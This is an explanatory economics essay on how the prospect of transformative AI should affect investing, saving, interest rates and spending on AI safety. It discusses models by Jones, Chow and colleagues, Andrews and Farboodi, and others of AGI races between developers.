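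These objections affect an investor differently. If property rights collapse altogether, every fund is worth nothing, so that outcome, like extinction, has no bearing on which fund she should choose. The warning from the aristocracy does affect her choice, because in that future money is still useful but established companies do badly. This gives her a reason to spread her savings more widely, including into new firms if she can buy them at a reasonable price.

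Most people worry less about missing out on a galaxy than about losing their wages in a country that offers little support. With γ = 2, a 1 percent chance of having to live on $8,000 a year gets a weight of 0.25, half that of the 50 percent chance of ordinary life in the example. An investor who fears this outcome should want assets that would still pay her an income if her work lost its value. These may include AI shares, but she would want to avoid the extreme gambles that Trammell and Patel recommend to people trying to catch up with the richest, because losing everything would leave her with no income.

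### Investments that change the risk

The analysis so far assumes that the investor's choices don't affect whether extinction happens. If her money speeds up dangerous AI, the calculation has to include the full harm of extinction, because her investment changes the probability of extinction as well as her wealth if it happens.

A small investor's investment has a tiny effect on her own survival. Suppose that investing $1 trillion in AI development raises the probability of extinction by 10 percentage points, and that every dollar contributes equally. An extra $10,000 then raises the probability by one in a billion. At $10 million per statistical life, that added risk costs the investor 1 cent. But eight billion people face the same added risk, so her investment causes eight deaths in expectation, at a total cost of $80 million.

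Those invented figures overstate the effect of buying shares on a stock exchange, because the money goes to the previous owner, not the company. Demand for the shares may still push up their price a little and help the company raise money. If only one dollar in a thousand became additional spending on AI development, the $10,000 would cause 0.008 deaths in expectation. That would still cost $80,000, eight times her investment.

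Investment in AI may also save lives, by bringing forward new medicines or by helping a careful developer compete with a reckless one. An investor who counts the expected deaths should count these benefits too, and the net effect could be good or bad. Investors in private companies have more influence than people who trade on the stock exchange, because they supply new money and can set conditions. On the assumptions above, someone who provided $10 billion would raise everyone's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, including their own, so even a purely selfish investor might care about the risk.

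A donor who wants to fund AI safety research may find that her money does the most good if AI is advancing quickly and people still have time to prevent a disaster. AI shares would probably be worth a lot in that situation, so holding them could give her more to spend when it is most useful. She would have to weigh that advantage against any extra danger that buying the shares creates.

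## Saving, borrowing and interest rates

Extinction risk gives a saver a reason to spend more now and save less, since she may not live to use her savings, though it may not affect which fund she should choose. Expecting to be rich also gives her a reason to save less, while expecting to live for centuries may give her a reason to save more. If enough people change how much they save for these reasons, interest rates change too. Several economists have tried to infer from interest rates whether investors expect transformative AI.

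### The saving rule

Suppose a woman can earn a real interest rate r, meaning interest after inflation. If she saves one more dollar this year, she loses its marginal utility, u′(c₀). Next year she has 1 + r more dollars to spend, and each adds u′(c₁). She discounts that gain by her pure time preference ρ and by the yearly hazard of extinction M. She is saving the right amount when one more dollar saved would leave her neither better nor worse off:

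u′(c₀) = (1 − ρ)(1 − M)(1 + r) · u′(c₁)

Economists call this the Euler equation. If her consumption grows at a rate g, its marginal utility falls by about γg a year, so for small rates the equation becomes

r ≈ ρ + M + γg

The right-hand side is the interest rate she needs to be willing to delay spending. A single saver takes r as given and changes her spending until the rule holds. When everyone wants to spend more at once, the economy can't produce all the extra goods, so r rises until people are willing to wait. The table applies the rule with ρ at 1 percent.

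| What people expect | Interest rate, γ = 1 | Interest rate, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 3% | 5% |
| 2% growth, 1% yearly extinction risk | 4% | 6% |
| 10% growth, no extinction risk | 11% | 21% |
| 10% growth, 1% yearly extinction risk | 12% | 22% |

As in the choice between funds, it makes no difference here how bad extinction would be.

For a selfish saver without insurance, her individual annual risk of death, m, is another reason to spend early, so she needs an interest rate of about ρ + M + m + γg to save. Raising her remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 lowers m from 2.5 to 0.07 percent a year, so she will save at an interest rate 2.4 percentage points lower. The effect is smaller for someone who values her heirs' consumption as much as her own.

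### What annuities can insure

In 1965 the economist Menahem Yaari showed how a saver can remove her own risk of death from this calculation. Suppose 1,000 people each put $10,000 into a fund that earns 2 percent, and agree to divide the money among the survivors after a year. If 25 of them die, the other 975 receive about $10,460 each, a return of 4.6 percent. A lifetime annuity works the same way. If it is fairly priced, it pays survivors roughly r + m, and the extra m compensates them for the chance of dying before they can spend the money. The individual hazard then appears on both sides of the rule and cancels out. Yaari concluded that people who don't want to leave an inheritance should put all their savings into fairly priced annuities.

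An annuity fund can pay surviving members more than the market rate because it gives them the shares of members who die. Extinction would leave no survivors to receive those shares, so no fund can pay an extra 1 percent of interest in return for a 1 percent extinction hazard.

Ordinary annuities don't protect against radical life extension either. Suppose an insurer charges $100,000 for an income of $4,500 a year, expecting customers to live another 40 years on average and its investments to earn 2 percent a year. If medicine then cuts their death rate to 0.07 percent a year, the insurer has to keep paying nearly all of them, and the money runs out after about 30 years. The annuity would protect a customer who lived much longer than other people, but it would protect customers if everyone lived longer only if the insurer held assets that became more valuable in that case.

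### How much less to save

In an invented example, a woman has wealth of 100 to spread over two thirty-year periods. She has log utility, doesn't discount the future and earns no interest or wages. In normal times she consumes 50 in each period.

Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance of extinction before the second period. With log utility, she should divide her wealth between the periods in proportion to the probability that she will need it in each, which is 1 for the first and 0.8 for the second. She therefore consumes 100/1.8, or 55.6, now. If there is a further 40 percent chance of abundance so great that her savings hardly matter, the probability that she will need them falls to 0.4. She then consumes 100/1.4, or 71.4, now and saves 28.6.

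She still saves more than a quarter of her wealth, although there is a 60 percent chance that her savings will do her no good. The less she saves, the poorer she will be if the future is ordinary, and the more each dollar would help her then. With γ = 2 she responds even less, consuming 61.3 now.

If everyone in an economy felt this way but output was fixed at 50 per person in each period, average consumption could not exceed 50. Interest rates would have to rise until people with log utility were content to consume 50 now. With a 20 percent extinction risk, interest would have to be 25 percent over the thirty years, or 0.75 percent a year. If abundance was also possible, it would have to be 150 percent, or 3.1 percent a year.

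### Saving for centuries

A long life without wages can reverse this advice. Suppose the woman has a 20 percent chance of an ordinary second period and a 20 percent chance of living for ten more periods, or 300 years, on her savings alone. Extinction and abundance still make up the other 60 percent. Her savings now have a weight of 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.2, so she should consume only 100/3.2, or 31.3, in the first period. Shifting half of the ordinary outcome's probability to a much longer life more than doubles her savings, from 28.6 to 68.8.

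Discounting weakens this effect. If she discounts the later periods so heavily that all ten together count as three, she again consumes 55.6 now. Interest also makes centuries of life much cheaper to fund than they look, because someone with enough savings can live on the interest alone. The table shows the savings she would need in order to spend $40,000 a year with no income besides interest.

| Real interest rate | Needed for 30 years | Needed for 1,400 years |
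|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.03 million | $4 million |
| 2% | $0.90 million | $2 million |
| 5% | $0.61 million | $0.80 million |

At 5 percent interest, a lifespan almost fifty times as long requires only 30 percent more savings. If AI raises interest rates, savers may therefore find it easy to pay for a longer life. A long life is financially dangerous when returns are low and the saver has no work. A woman who stops ageing and can still earn a wage needs less savings than someone approaching retirement today, since she has many more years to earn.

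### Interest rates as a forecast

If the saving rule describes people with money to lend, their expectations about AI should affect bond prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates are a good way to measure those expectations. The prospect of either fast growth or extinction would raise these rates. Extinction risk would lower share prices, but fast growth could raise or lower them. With log utility and a ρ of 1 percent, growth of 1 percent a year implies an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies a rate of 31 percent.

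To test the link between growth and interest rates, they compare ten-year growth forecasts with ten-year rates, using surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. They measure real rates from inflation-linked bonds where possible. Elsewhere they subtract forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, and they also adjust for the risk that governments will default. When expected growth was one percentage point higher, real rates were between 0.2 and 1 point higher, and about 0.5 on average. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, high real rates also tended to come before decades of faster growth.

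These results support the direction of the effect, but expected growth explained only 1 to 27 percent of the variation in interest rates. The main estimates also exclude cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although including them doesn't change the direction of the results. Transformative AI, as they define it, would raise growth by about 28 percentage points. At the average slope, that would raise interest rates by about 15 points. This is half the increase implied by the log-utility calculation, and both figures are far outside the range of the data.

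When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument online in January 2023, they concluded that markets were decisively rejecting the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. Real rates have since risen. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He considered this within the historical range and far below what it would be if investors were confident of transformative AI. He thought borrowing to build data centres was probably already pushing rates up, but attributed most of the increase since the pandemic to the fight against inflation.

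A chance of transformative AI affects interest rates much less than certainty would. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in T years, and money has a probability q of being worthless by then because of extinction or extreme abundance. Buyers then pay only 1 − q times as much for the bond, which raises its yearly yield by −log(1 − q)/T. The table gives this increase in percentage points.

| Chance that money is worthless at maturity | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
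|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 7.7 |

If the thirty-year rate would be 2 percent without AI, as in Chow and colleagues' log-utility example, a rate of 2.75 percent allows for a 20 percent chance that money will be worthless within thirty years. With γ = 2, the rate without AI would be 3 percent, so a rate of 2.75 percent would not allow for any such chance. Long-term rates can therefore rule out widespread near-certainty about transformative AI, but they can't distinguish a one-in-five chance from no chance. Halperin similarly says that growth of 10 percent would certainly push rates up a lot, while an increase in growth to 5 percent would be hard to detect.

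### Objections to the forecast

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI leads to new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, people have a reason to save for them even if they expect to own far more of today's goods. Chow and colleagues accept this point and cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that a steady supply of new goods can keep the marginal utility of money high forever. In that case, extinction risk would still raise interest rates, but faster growth wouldn't.

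Interest rates would also not respond to growth if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's. A boom that enriched everyone equally would then leave each person's marginal utility unchanged.

Another objection is that hardly anyone can borrow on the expectation that the world will end. Banks require collateral and regular repayments, and they won't lend a young person her lifetime income just because she expects to die at 40. Even if they would, the loan would be less attractive than it seems. Suppose she puts a 50 percent chance on extinction within thirty years and borrows $10,000 at 2.75 percent, to be repaid at the end. She will owe about $22,600 if the world survives, so her expected repayment is $11,300, more than she borrowed. She would also have to repay the loan only if the world survives, which is when she would need savings.

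Interest rates can rise without any such borrowing, because people who already save can save less. Chow and colleagues review models in which most households can't borrow, and find that growth and extinction risk still raise interest rates. In these models, the interest rate depends on whoever most wants to save. If that person worries about losing her income, the rate is lower than the simple rule predicts, but in the basic version it rises just as much with expected growth. In other versions, the size of that rise depends on how closely her income follows the economy's.

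Investors may also be wrong about AI. Chow and colleagues reply that it is reasonable to start by assuming markets are efficient, meaning that prices already reflect what investors can know. A trader who foresees transformative AI can make money before it arrives. If the yield on a thirty-year bond rises from 2.75 to 5.75 percent, its price falls by 58 percent, and anyone who bet against it profits. But other investors have to change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. Markets become good at predicting company profits partly because traders who are often right gain more money to trade with. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so no trader has a record of predicting it.

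### Why good news about AI might lower rates

The latest version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) measures how US government bond yields moved around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields changed little after the other 13.

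Under the simple saving rule, good news about AI should raise yields, because it should raise expected growth. With γ = 2, the average fall in yields would mean that each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the rule multiplies growth by γ. Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by about 1.5 points or the yearly chance by 2.9, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large.

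The chance of an extreme outcome cannot be the only thing that changed. Ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability alone would not affect their relative price. But ordinary long-term bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones. Other news could still explain some of the pattern. The pattern remains after several checks for this, but there are so few releases that removing certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

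One explanation is that investors fear for their own incomes. Suppose γ is 2, ρ is 1 percent and consumption normally grows at 2 percent, so the interest rate is about 5 percent. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction raises the rate to 6 percent. If there is instead a 1 percent yearly chance that a bond buyer's consumption halves, the rate falls to less than 2 percent, because she would value savings much more in that outcome. People who expect AI to make others rich and themselves poor may therefore buy more bonds when AI improves.

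Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, builds a model of this kind. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), safe interest rates fall to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. The return investors demand on shares above the safe rate rises from 6 to more than 20 percentage points.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss two other explanations. One is that AI may enrich wealthy households, which save a large part of any gain and put some of those savings into bonds. The other is that faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, although the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases. They don't claim to know which explanation is right. If any of the three is right, low interest rates could mean that investors take transformative AI seriously, and Chow and colleagues'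 inference would fail.

### Competing for a share of AI labour

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that expectations of transformative AI would raise interest rates sharply. Its model assumes that AI takes over human work, that the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems, and that each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. A dollar saved beforehand therefore earns a claim on AI labour as well as its usual return, which gives households a strong reason to save more.

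In Maresca's model, competition for a share of AI labour raises interest rates, even though more saving usually lowers them. People accept lower returns from capital in production because owning it also improves their position when AI arrives. A household that lends its wealth gives up that advantage and has to be compensated for it. If a machine earns 3 percent a year and the claim on AI labour that comes with it has an expected value of another 9 percent, nobody who could buy the machine would lend for much less than 12 percent. When AI labour is shared in proportion to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition.

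The competition is partly self-defeating. If two equally wealthy households both double their savings, each still gets half of the AI labour. They end up with more machines, but neither gets the larger share it gave up consumption for.

Interest rates show little sign of this race. If one-year rates were 10 percent for ten years and then 2 percent for twenty, the thirty-year rate would be about 4.7 percent, well above Halperin's figure of 2.75 percent. Investors may not expect transformative AI soon, or they may not expect their savings to determine how much of it they control. The second is easy to believe, since a government could tax and redistribute the income, or the leading AI companies might keep it for their existing owners.

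### How people respond to a shorter future

Evidence from people facing early death mostly supports the saving rule. Chow and colleagues review several studies in which people who expected longer lives invested more in the future:

- In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education.
- In another Malawian study, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. Those people then invested more in farming and livestock.
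- Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.
- In Sri Lanka, maternal deaths fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953, and years of education rose by 3 percent for each year added to life expectancy.

These studies concern individual deaths. A Malawian farmer who expects to die may still buy cattle for his children. The prospect of extinction would remove that motive too, so its effect on saving could be larger. But people may not respond to AI risk as they would to a diagnosis, because doctors can give a prognosis with some confidence, whereas AI experts disagree about whether there is any danger.

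The closest historical parallel is the fear of nuclear war. The economist Joel Slemrod and his colleagues compared American saving with polls about the likelihood of nuclear war and with the Doomsday Clock, on which scientists show how close they think the world is to disaster. He also compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s and found that people saved less where they thought nuclear war more likely. He and the political scientist Bruce Russett analysed a 1990 survey of 431 Americans.

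Chow and colleagues' 2023 draft states that greater fear of war went with more saving in the American survey, which would contradict both their theory and the comparison between countries. This is probably an error, since Russett and Slemrod's 1993 article on the survey is titled *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. All of this evidence is correlational, and the countries and people who feared war less also differed in other ways. Unlike extinction, a nuclear war would probably have left survivors with a use for their savings.

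Some people who work on AI risk have acted on their forecasts. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in August 2025 that he doesn't put money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the magazine that he expects everything to be automated by the time he could use such savings, if people are still here. These are the two reasons for saving less in the two-period example. A few interviews are too little evidence to tell how common such decisions are.

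### Whether to keep a retirement account

Denkenberger's rule is to multiply normal saving by the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived. In the two-period example, that means saving 0.4 × 50, or 20, but the woman should save 28.6 with log utility and 38.7 with γ = 2. The rule cuts saving too much because it ignores that each remaining dollar of savings becomes more valuable as she saves less.

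The next table shows how much, with log utility, she would lose from different choices. Each loss is measured as the percentage cut in first-period consumption that would be equally bad.

| Amount saved | Loss if there is a 60% chance that savings are useless | Loss if there is no such chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 0% |
| 28.6 | 0% | 18% |
| 5 | 34% | 81% |

Someone who responds to her AI forecast by saving almost nothing does much worse than if she had ignored AI, even when the forecast is correct. A moderate cut in saving does her relatively little harm if the forecast is wrong.

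A state pension weakens this argument. If she were sure of a pension of 20 in the second period, she would save 40 in normal times and 14.3 with her AI forecast, close to the 16 that Denkenberger's rule gives. With log utility, saving nothing would then cost her 6 percent of first-period consumption, and ignoring AI would still cost 12 percent. With γ = 2, ignoring AI would again be much better than saving nothing. Acting on an AI forecast is therefore less risky for people with generous pensions than for people who depend entirely on their savings.

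The example also leaves out that many American employers add to what their workers put into retirement accounts. If an employer adds 50 cents for every dollar, and the worker later pays the usual 10 percent penalty for withdrawing the money early, she gets back $1.35 before income tax for each dollar she contributed. As long as the employer's money is legally hers by then and the plan lets her withdraw it, she comes out ahead even if she never expects to reach retirement age. Unmatched contributions are harder to justify for someone who expects to need the money soon, perhaps because AI threatens her job. She may prefer an ordinary savings account with no withdrawal penalty.

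Savings also let her change her mind. If she saves until 45 and it then becomes clear that AI will make everyone rich, she can spend the money over the following years and will have lost little. If she has saved nothing by 45 and AI has fallen short of expectations, she has only about twenty working years left to catch up.

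## Spending to reduce the risk, and who has reason to pay

A saver can't change the chance of extinction, but a government may be able to lower it by paying for AI safety research. Each person would then gain the reduction in probability multiplied by the whole value of their remaining life. Extinction didn't affect how the investor with four possible futures chose between funds, but moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to ordinary life would be worth 1.33 to her, or about $53,000.

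### Covid and the price of a 1 percent risk

Jones begins his paper on safety spending with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people avoided a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

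Jones accepts that the comparison is loose. The pandemic was short, and nobody showed that 4 percent was the right amount to lose. An earlier model by Jones and two colleagues implied that society would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

Jones makes a more direct estimate. At $10 million per life, an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person, which he rounds to 5 percent. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so the estimate should be lower if spending removes only part of it.

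### Jones's model of safety spending

In the model, a representative person has income y and spends x of it on safety over a period of about ten years. The danger comes once, at the end of the period, and kills her with probability δ(x). She maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·βV

where V is the value of the rest of her life and β discounts it to the present. At the best level of spending, another dollar of consumption is worth as much to her as the safety it could buy:

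u′(y − x) = −δ′(x)·βV

The right-hand side contains V, the level of utility, which was absent from the choice between funds.

Jones has no data on the effect of safety spending, so he also has to assume how well it works. In his baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Each additional year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that remained.

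He sets γ at 2 and values a life at 180 years of average consumption. By the end of the ten years, someone who is 40 today has only 30 years of life left. With a discount rate of 1 percent, those years are worth about 122 years of consumption today.

In the model, optimal spending on AI safety is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also draws 10 million random combinations of inputs, with the risk between 0 and 2 percent, the removable share between 0 and 100 percent, the value of life between $5 million and $15 million, and the period between 5 and 20 years. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across these combinations. About 65 percent of them justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP, and 33 percent justify no spending, usually because the risk is small and money does little to reduce it.

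These estimates count only people now alive. When Jones adds one future generation of the same size, with twice as much life ahead of each person, the value at stake triples. Optimal spending rises to 29.5 percent of GDP in the baseline and to an average of 18.4 percent across the simulations, and the share of combinations that justify no spending falls to 15 percent.

### Counting the cost in every year

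These percentages are much too high because the model measures the benefit of safety in years of consumption but includes only one year of the cost. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of income, while the third of a percentage point of risk it removes is worth 0.41 years, at 122 years of consumption per life. Jones puts the value of eliminating all the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP. That is 6 percent a year over ten years, so spending 15.8 percent a year could not be worthwhile. The error is in the March 2025 draft, and Jones used the same calculation in slides that August.

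The second column of the table gives the model's original results, with the 5 and 10 percent rows calculated from its equations. The third column gives corrected results, which count the cost in all ten years.

| Case | Original answer, % of GDP a year | Corrected answer, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2 | 0 |
| 1% risk, with one future generation | 29.5 | 2.7 |
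| 5% risk | 33 | 8.3 |
| 10% risk | 40 | 15.8 |

In the baseline, the first dollar of safety spending now buys only 42 cents' worth of survival, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above 2.4 percent. In the simulations, the share of combinations that justify no spending rises from one-third to well over three-quarters.

After the correction, the model still supports spending over 8 percent of GDP a year at a 5 percent risk, the researchers' median estimate, even without counting future generations. It no longer supports the claim that a 1 percent risk is enough.

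The baseline also leaves out the benefit to people in other countries. Research that keeps AI from killing Americans protects everyone else too, and Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. If the United States alone paid for the research but valued every life on Earth equally, the first dollar spent would buy about $10 worth of survival instead of 42 cents.

### What does a dollar of safety research buy?

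In his slides, Jones says that spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, is straightforward to justify. Readers can check this without his model. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so $100 billion is a good investment for them if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.997 percent.

That threshold seems low, but nobody knows whether spending would meet it. Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, the first $100 billion lowers the risk by only 0.0012 points. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, makes a far more optimistic assumption. He models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its systems more capable and making them safer. In one scenario, the company gives up the equivalent of about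 two months of normal services to customers and uses the computing power for safety early on, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. That removes about a third of the risk for a tiny fraction of a year's GDP, whereas in Jones's baseline spending a whole year's GDP removes a quarter. Gan presents his numbers as a scenario, not an estimate.

Researchers can't close this gap by looking at past results, because when a catastrophe doesn't happen, there is no record of what prevented it. They can measure whether a technique makes today's systems more obedient, but it may not work on much more capable ones. Some safety research also makes AI more capable. A technique that gets a system to follow instructions reliably makes it more useful to customers, which could mean dangerous systems are built sooner.

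The same overlap makes current spending hard to measure. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to safety work over four years, and a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. Gan's reference case assumes a safety share of 5 percent. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, claims that total spending is less than a thousandth of the $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year that Jones recommends. That would put actual spending in October 2025 below $1.5 billion a year. The source is a pseudonymous forum post written with the help of AI, so the figure is only a rough indication.

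If spending is that low, the first question is whether to spend another $1 billion, not 8 percent of GDP. Counting only the benefit to Americans, the $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 1 in 3.4 million. Someone who doubts that safety research works could still reject the spending, but only if they were very confident that the research does almost nothing, or that it speeds up dangerous AI enough to cancel the benefit.

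### What governments spend on asteroids

Chevalier (2025) discusses Jones's paper in *Existential AI risk* and looks at how much governments spend to prevent extinction from an asteroid impact. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres across or larger by 2020, but it provided little money at first. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid.

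She puts the yearly chance that an asteroid devastates the United States at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the NASA programme has halved it. Over ten years, that would save about 4,100 American lives on average. The programme cost at most $3 billion, so the government paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would imply over the same ten years. Europe spent about half as much per person, and other countries spent almost nothing.

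The details of this estimate are debatable. Part of the 2.4 in a million comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city rather than a country. Excluding them raises the cost per American life to about $1.2 million. But an asteroid that ended civilisation would also kill people in other countries. If it killed all eight billion people, the cost per life would fall to about $50,000.

A low price doesn't by itself show that people place a low value on survival. A family that buys a $20 smoke alarm may value its safety at far more than that. To show that governments undervalue these lives, Chevalier has to assume that more money would have bought more protection at the same price. Congress left its own asteroid search largely unfunded for years, which suggests that such opportunities existed.

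Governments may underspend on reducing extinction risk because voters struggle with tiny probabilities, although asteroid defence is popular. Chevalier cites a 2023 poll in which 60 percent of Americans called it NASA's highest priority and only 9 percent thought NASA shouldn't do it. Each country also has a reason to let others pay, since it benefits either way, whereas people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves. A third possibility is that voters consider extinction less bad than the same number of separate deaths, in which case Jones's method is wrong.

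The first two explanations fit the evidence better. The US government spends far more per life on road safety, and it would be odd to value a person's life at $13 million when the threat is a car crash and $0.75 million when it is an asteroid. But the asteroid programme shows only that governments don't follow Jones's benchmark, not that the benchmark is right. Governments may follow it even less for AI, because nobody can calculate the probability of an AI disaster the way astronomers can calculate the probability of an impact from an asteroid's orbit. Chevalier reports that in the 2026 budgets, Congress and the president kept up spending on asteroid defence while cutting spending on AI risk.

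### Who gains from a safer system

In Jones's model, one representative person pays for safety and gets all the benefit. In practice, AI companies make most of the decisions that affect the risk. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion on more testing that would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The table shows what this is worth to different decision-makers if each life is valued at $10 million.

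| Who decides | What they count | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The company's owners, as investors | $1 trillion of future profits | $1 million |
| A country of 5 million people | Its citizens' lives | $50 million |
| The United States | 340 million lives | $3.4 billion |
| All countries together | 8 billion lives | $80 billion |

The testing would save 8,000 lives on average, yet a company interested only in profit would pay at most $1 million for it. Its managers' interest in their own survival adds little, since the reduction in risk is worth only $50,000 in total to 5,000 employees. The United States could justify paying for all the testing itself. A small country could not, although it would gain far more than its share of the cost if everyone contributed. Even if the average life worldwide were valued at $1 million instead of $10 million, the total benefit would be $8 billion.

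Economists call the harm that AI developers might do to everyone else an external cost. For ordinary accidents, courts reduce the problem by making companies pay damages, but nobody could sue after extinction. Governments would have to act beforehand by setting safety requirements, taxing risky development, or funding safety research themselves. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research, but he doesn't work out how the tax would affect competition between developers.

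### Why developers race

Investors who face great uncertainty usually do well to wait. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan considers it a puzzle that the United States and China are increasing their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Companies spend too little on safety because of the external cost, but each would also lose everything in a disaster, so it may seem strange that they build the technology at all.

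Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, explain this with a model of companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides a fixed budget between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes what the paper calls doom. As more companies enter, each spends a larger share of its budget on speed because it has more rivals to beat.

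When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an invented example, a company values being first at 5 and losing everything in a catastrophe at −100, and the winner's AGI has an 8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Being first is then worth 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 100, or −3.4, so the company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if its rivals will build it anyway, staying out has an expected value of −8, because the catastrophe would kill the company's owners too. Joining the race with a one-in-ten chance of winning has an expected value of about −7.5. Joining is better as long as it raises the risk of catastrophe by less than about half a percentage point.

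In this situation, caring more about survival changes the company's decision only to the extent that its own choices change the probability of catastrophe. Even if the catastrophe counted as −1,000, the company would still join a race whose danger it couldn't affect.

The companies can do better if one of them convincingly commits to moving more slowly and safely, because its rivals then have less reason to rush. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, this may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. A rule that binds everyone protects a careful company from being overtaken. A publicly funded project that put safety first could also make the race safer.

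In the model, restricting companies' resources always delays AGI, but whether this makes AGI safer depends on the number of competitors. With few companies, each uses part of any additional budget to make its system safer, so restrictions raise the chance that AGI ends in doom when it arrives. Jones's chip tax would then do harm unless the safety research it funded made up the difference. With many companies, restrictions make AGI safer.

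### Can two companies slow down together?

The companies in that model choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger until the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. Once it is ahead, there is some chance each year of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

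Suppose that a year of progress at top speed raises a company's own profit by 30 percent and lowers its rival's by 20 percent, and that safety knowledge advances half as fast as the companies can. If both race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 5 percent. These figures are invented, but with a constant hazard once AI is ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give the following results:

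- Below a hazard of 5 percent a year, the companies can't sustain a slower pace, because either would gain by racing.
- Between 5 and 15 percent, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 15 percent, a company gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing, so a permanent race is no longer stable.

The middle range is the most worrying. At a hazard of 10 percent a year, both companies would be better off slowing down, but neither gains by doing so alone. If they race for ten years, the chance of disaster is 63 percent.

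These companies accept so much danger because, in the model, they value survival only for the future profit it brings. They accept one more percentage point of yearly hazard for one more point of profit growth. The average American in Jones's calibration, with v = 6, would want about six points of consumption growth for the same increase in hazard. For 5 more points of growth, she would accept a hazard of up to about 0.8 percent a year, while the companies would accept 5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh note that cooperation would be easier if companies took any of the wider losses into account.

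Faster safety research would also give the companies less reason to race. If safety knowledge advanced at 80 percent of their top speed instead of 50 percent, racing would gain them less growth, and the two cutoffs would fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent. Money for safety research could therefore reduce the danger both by making each generation of AI safer and by discouraging racing. Jones's model leaves out the effect on racing.

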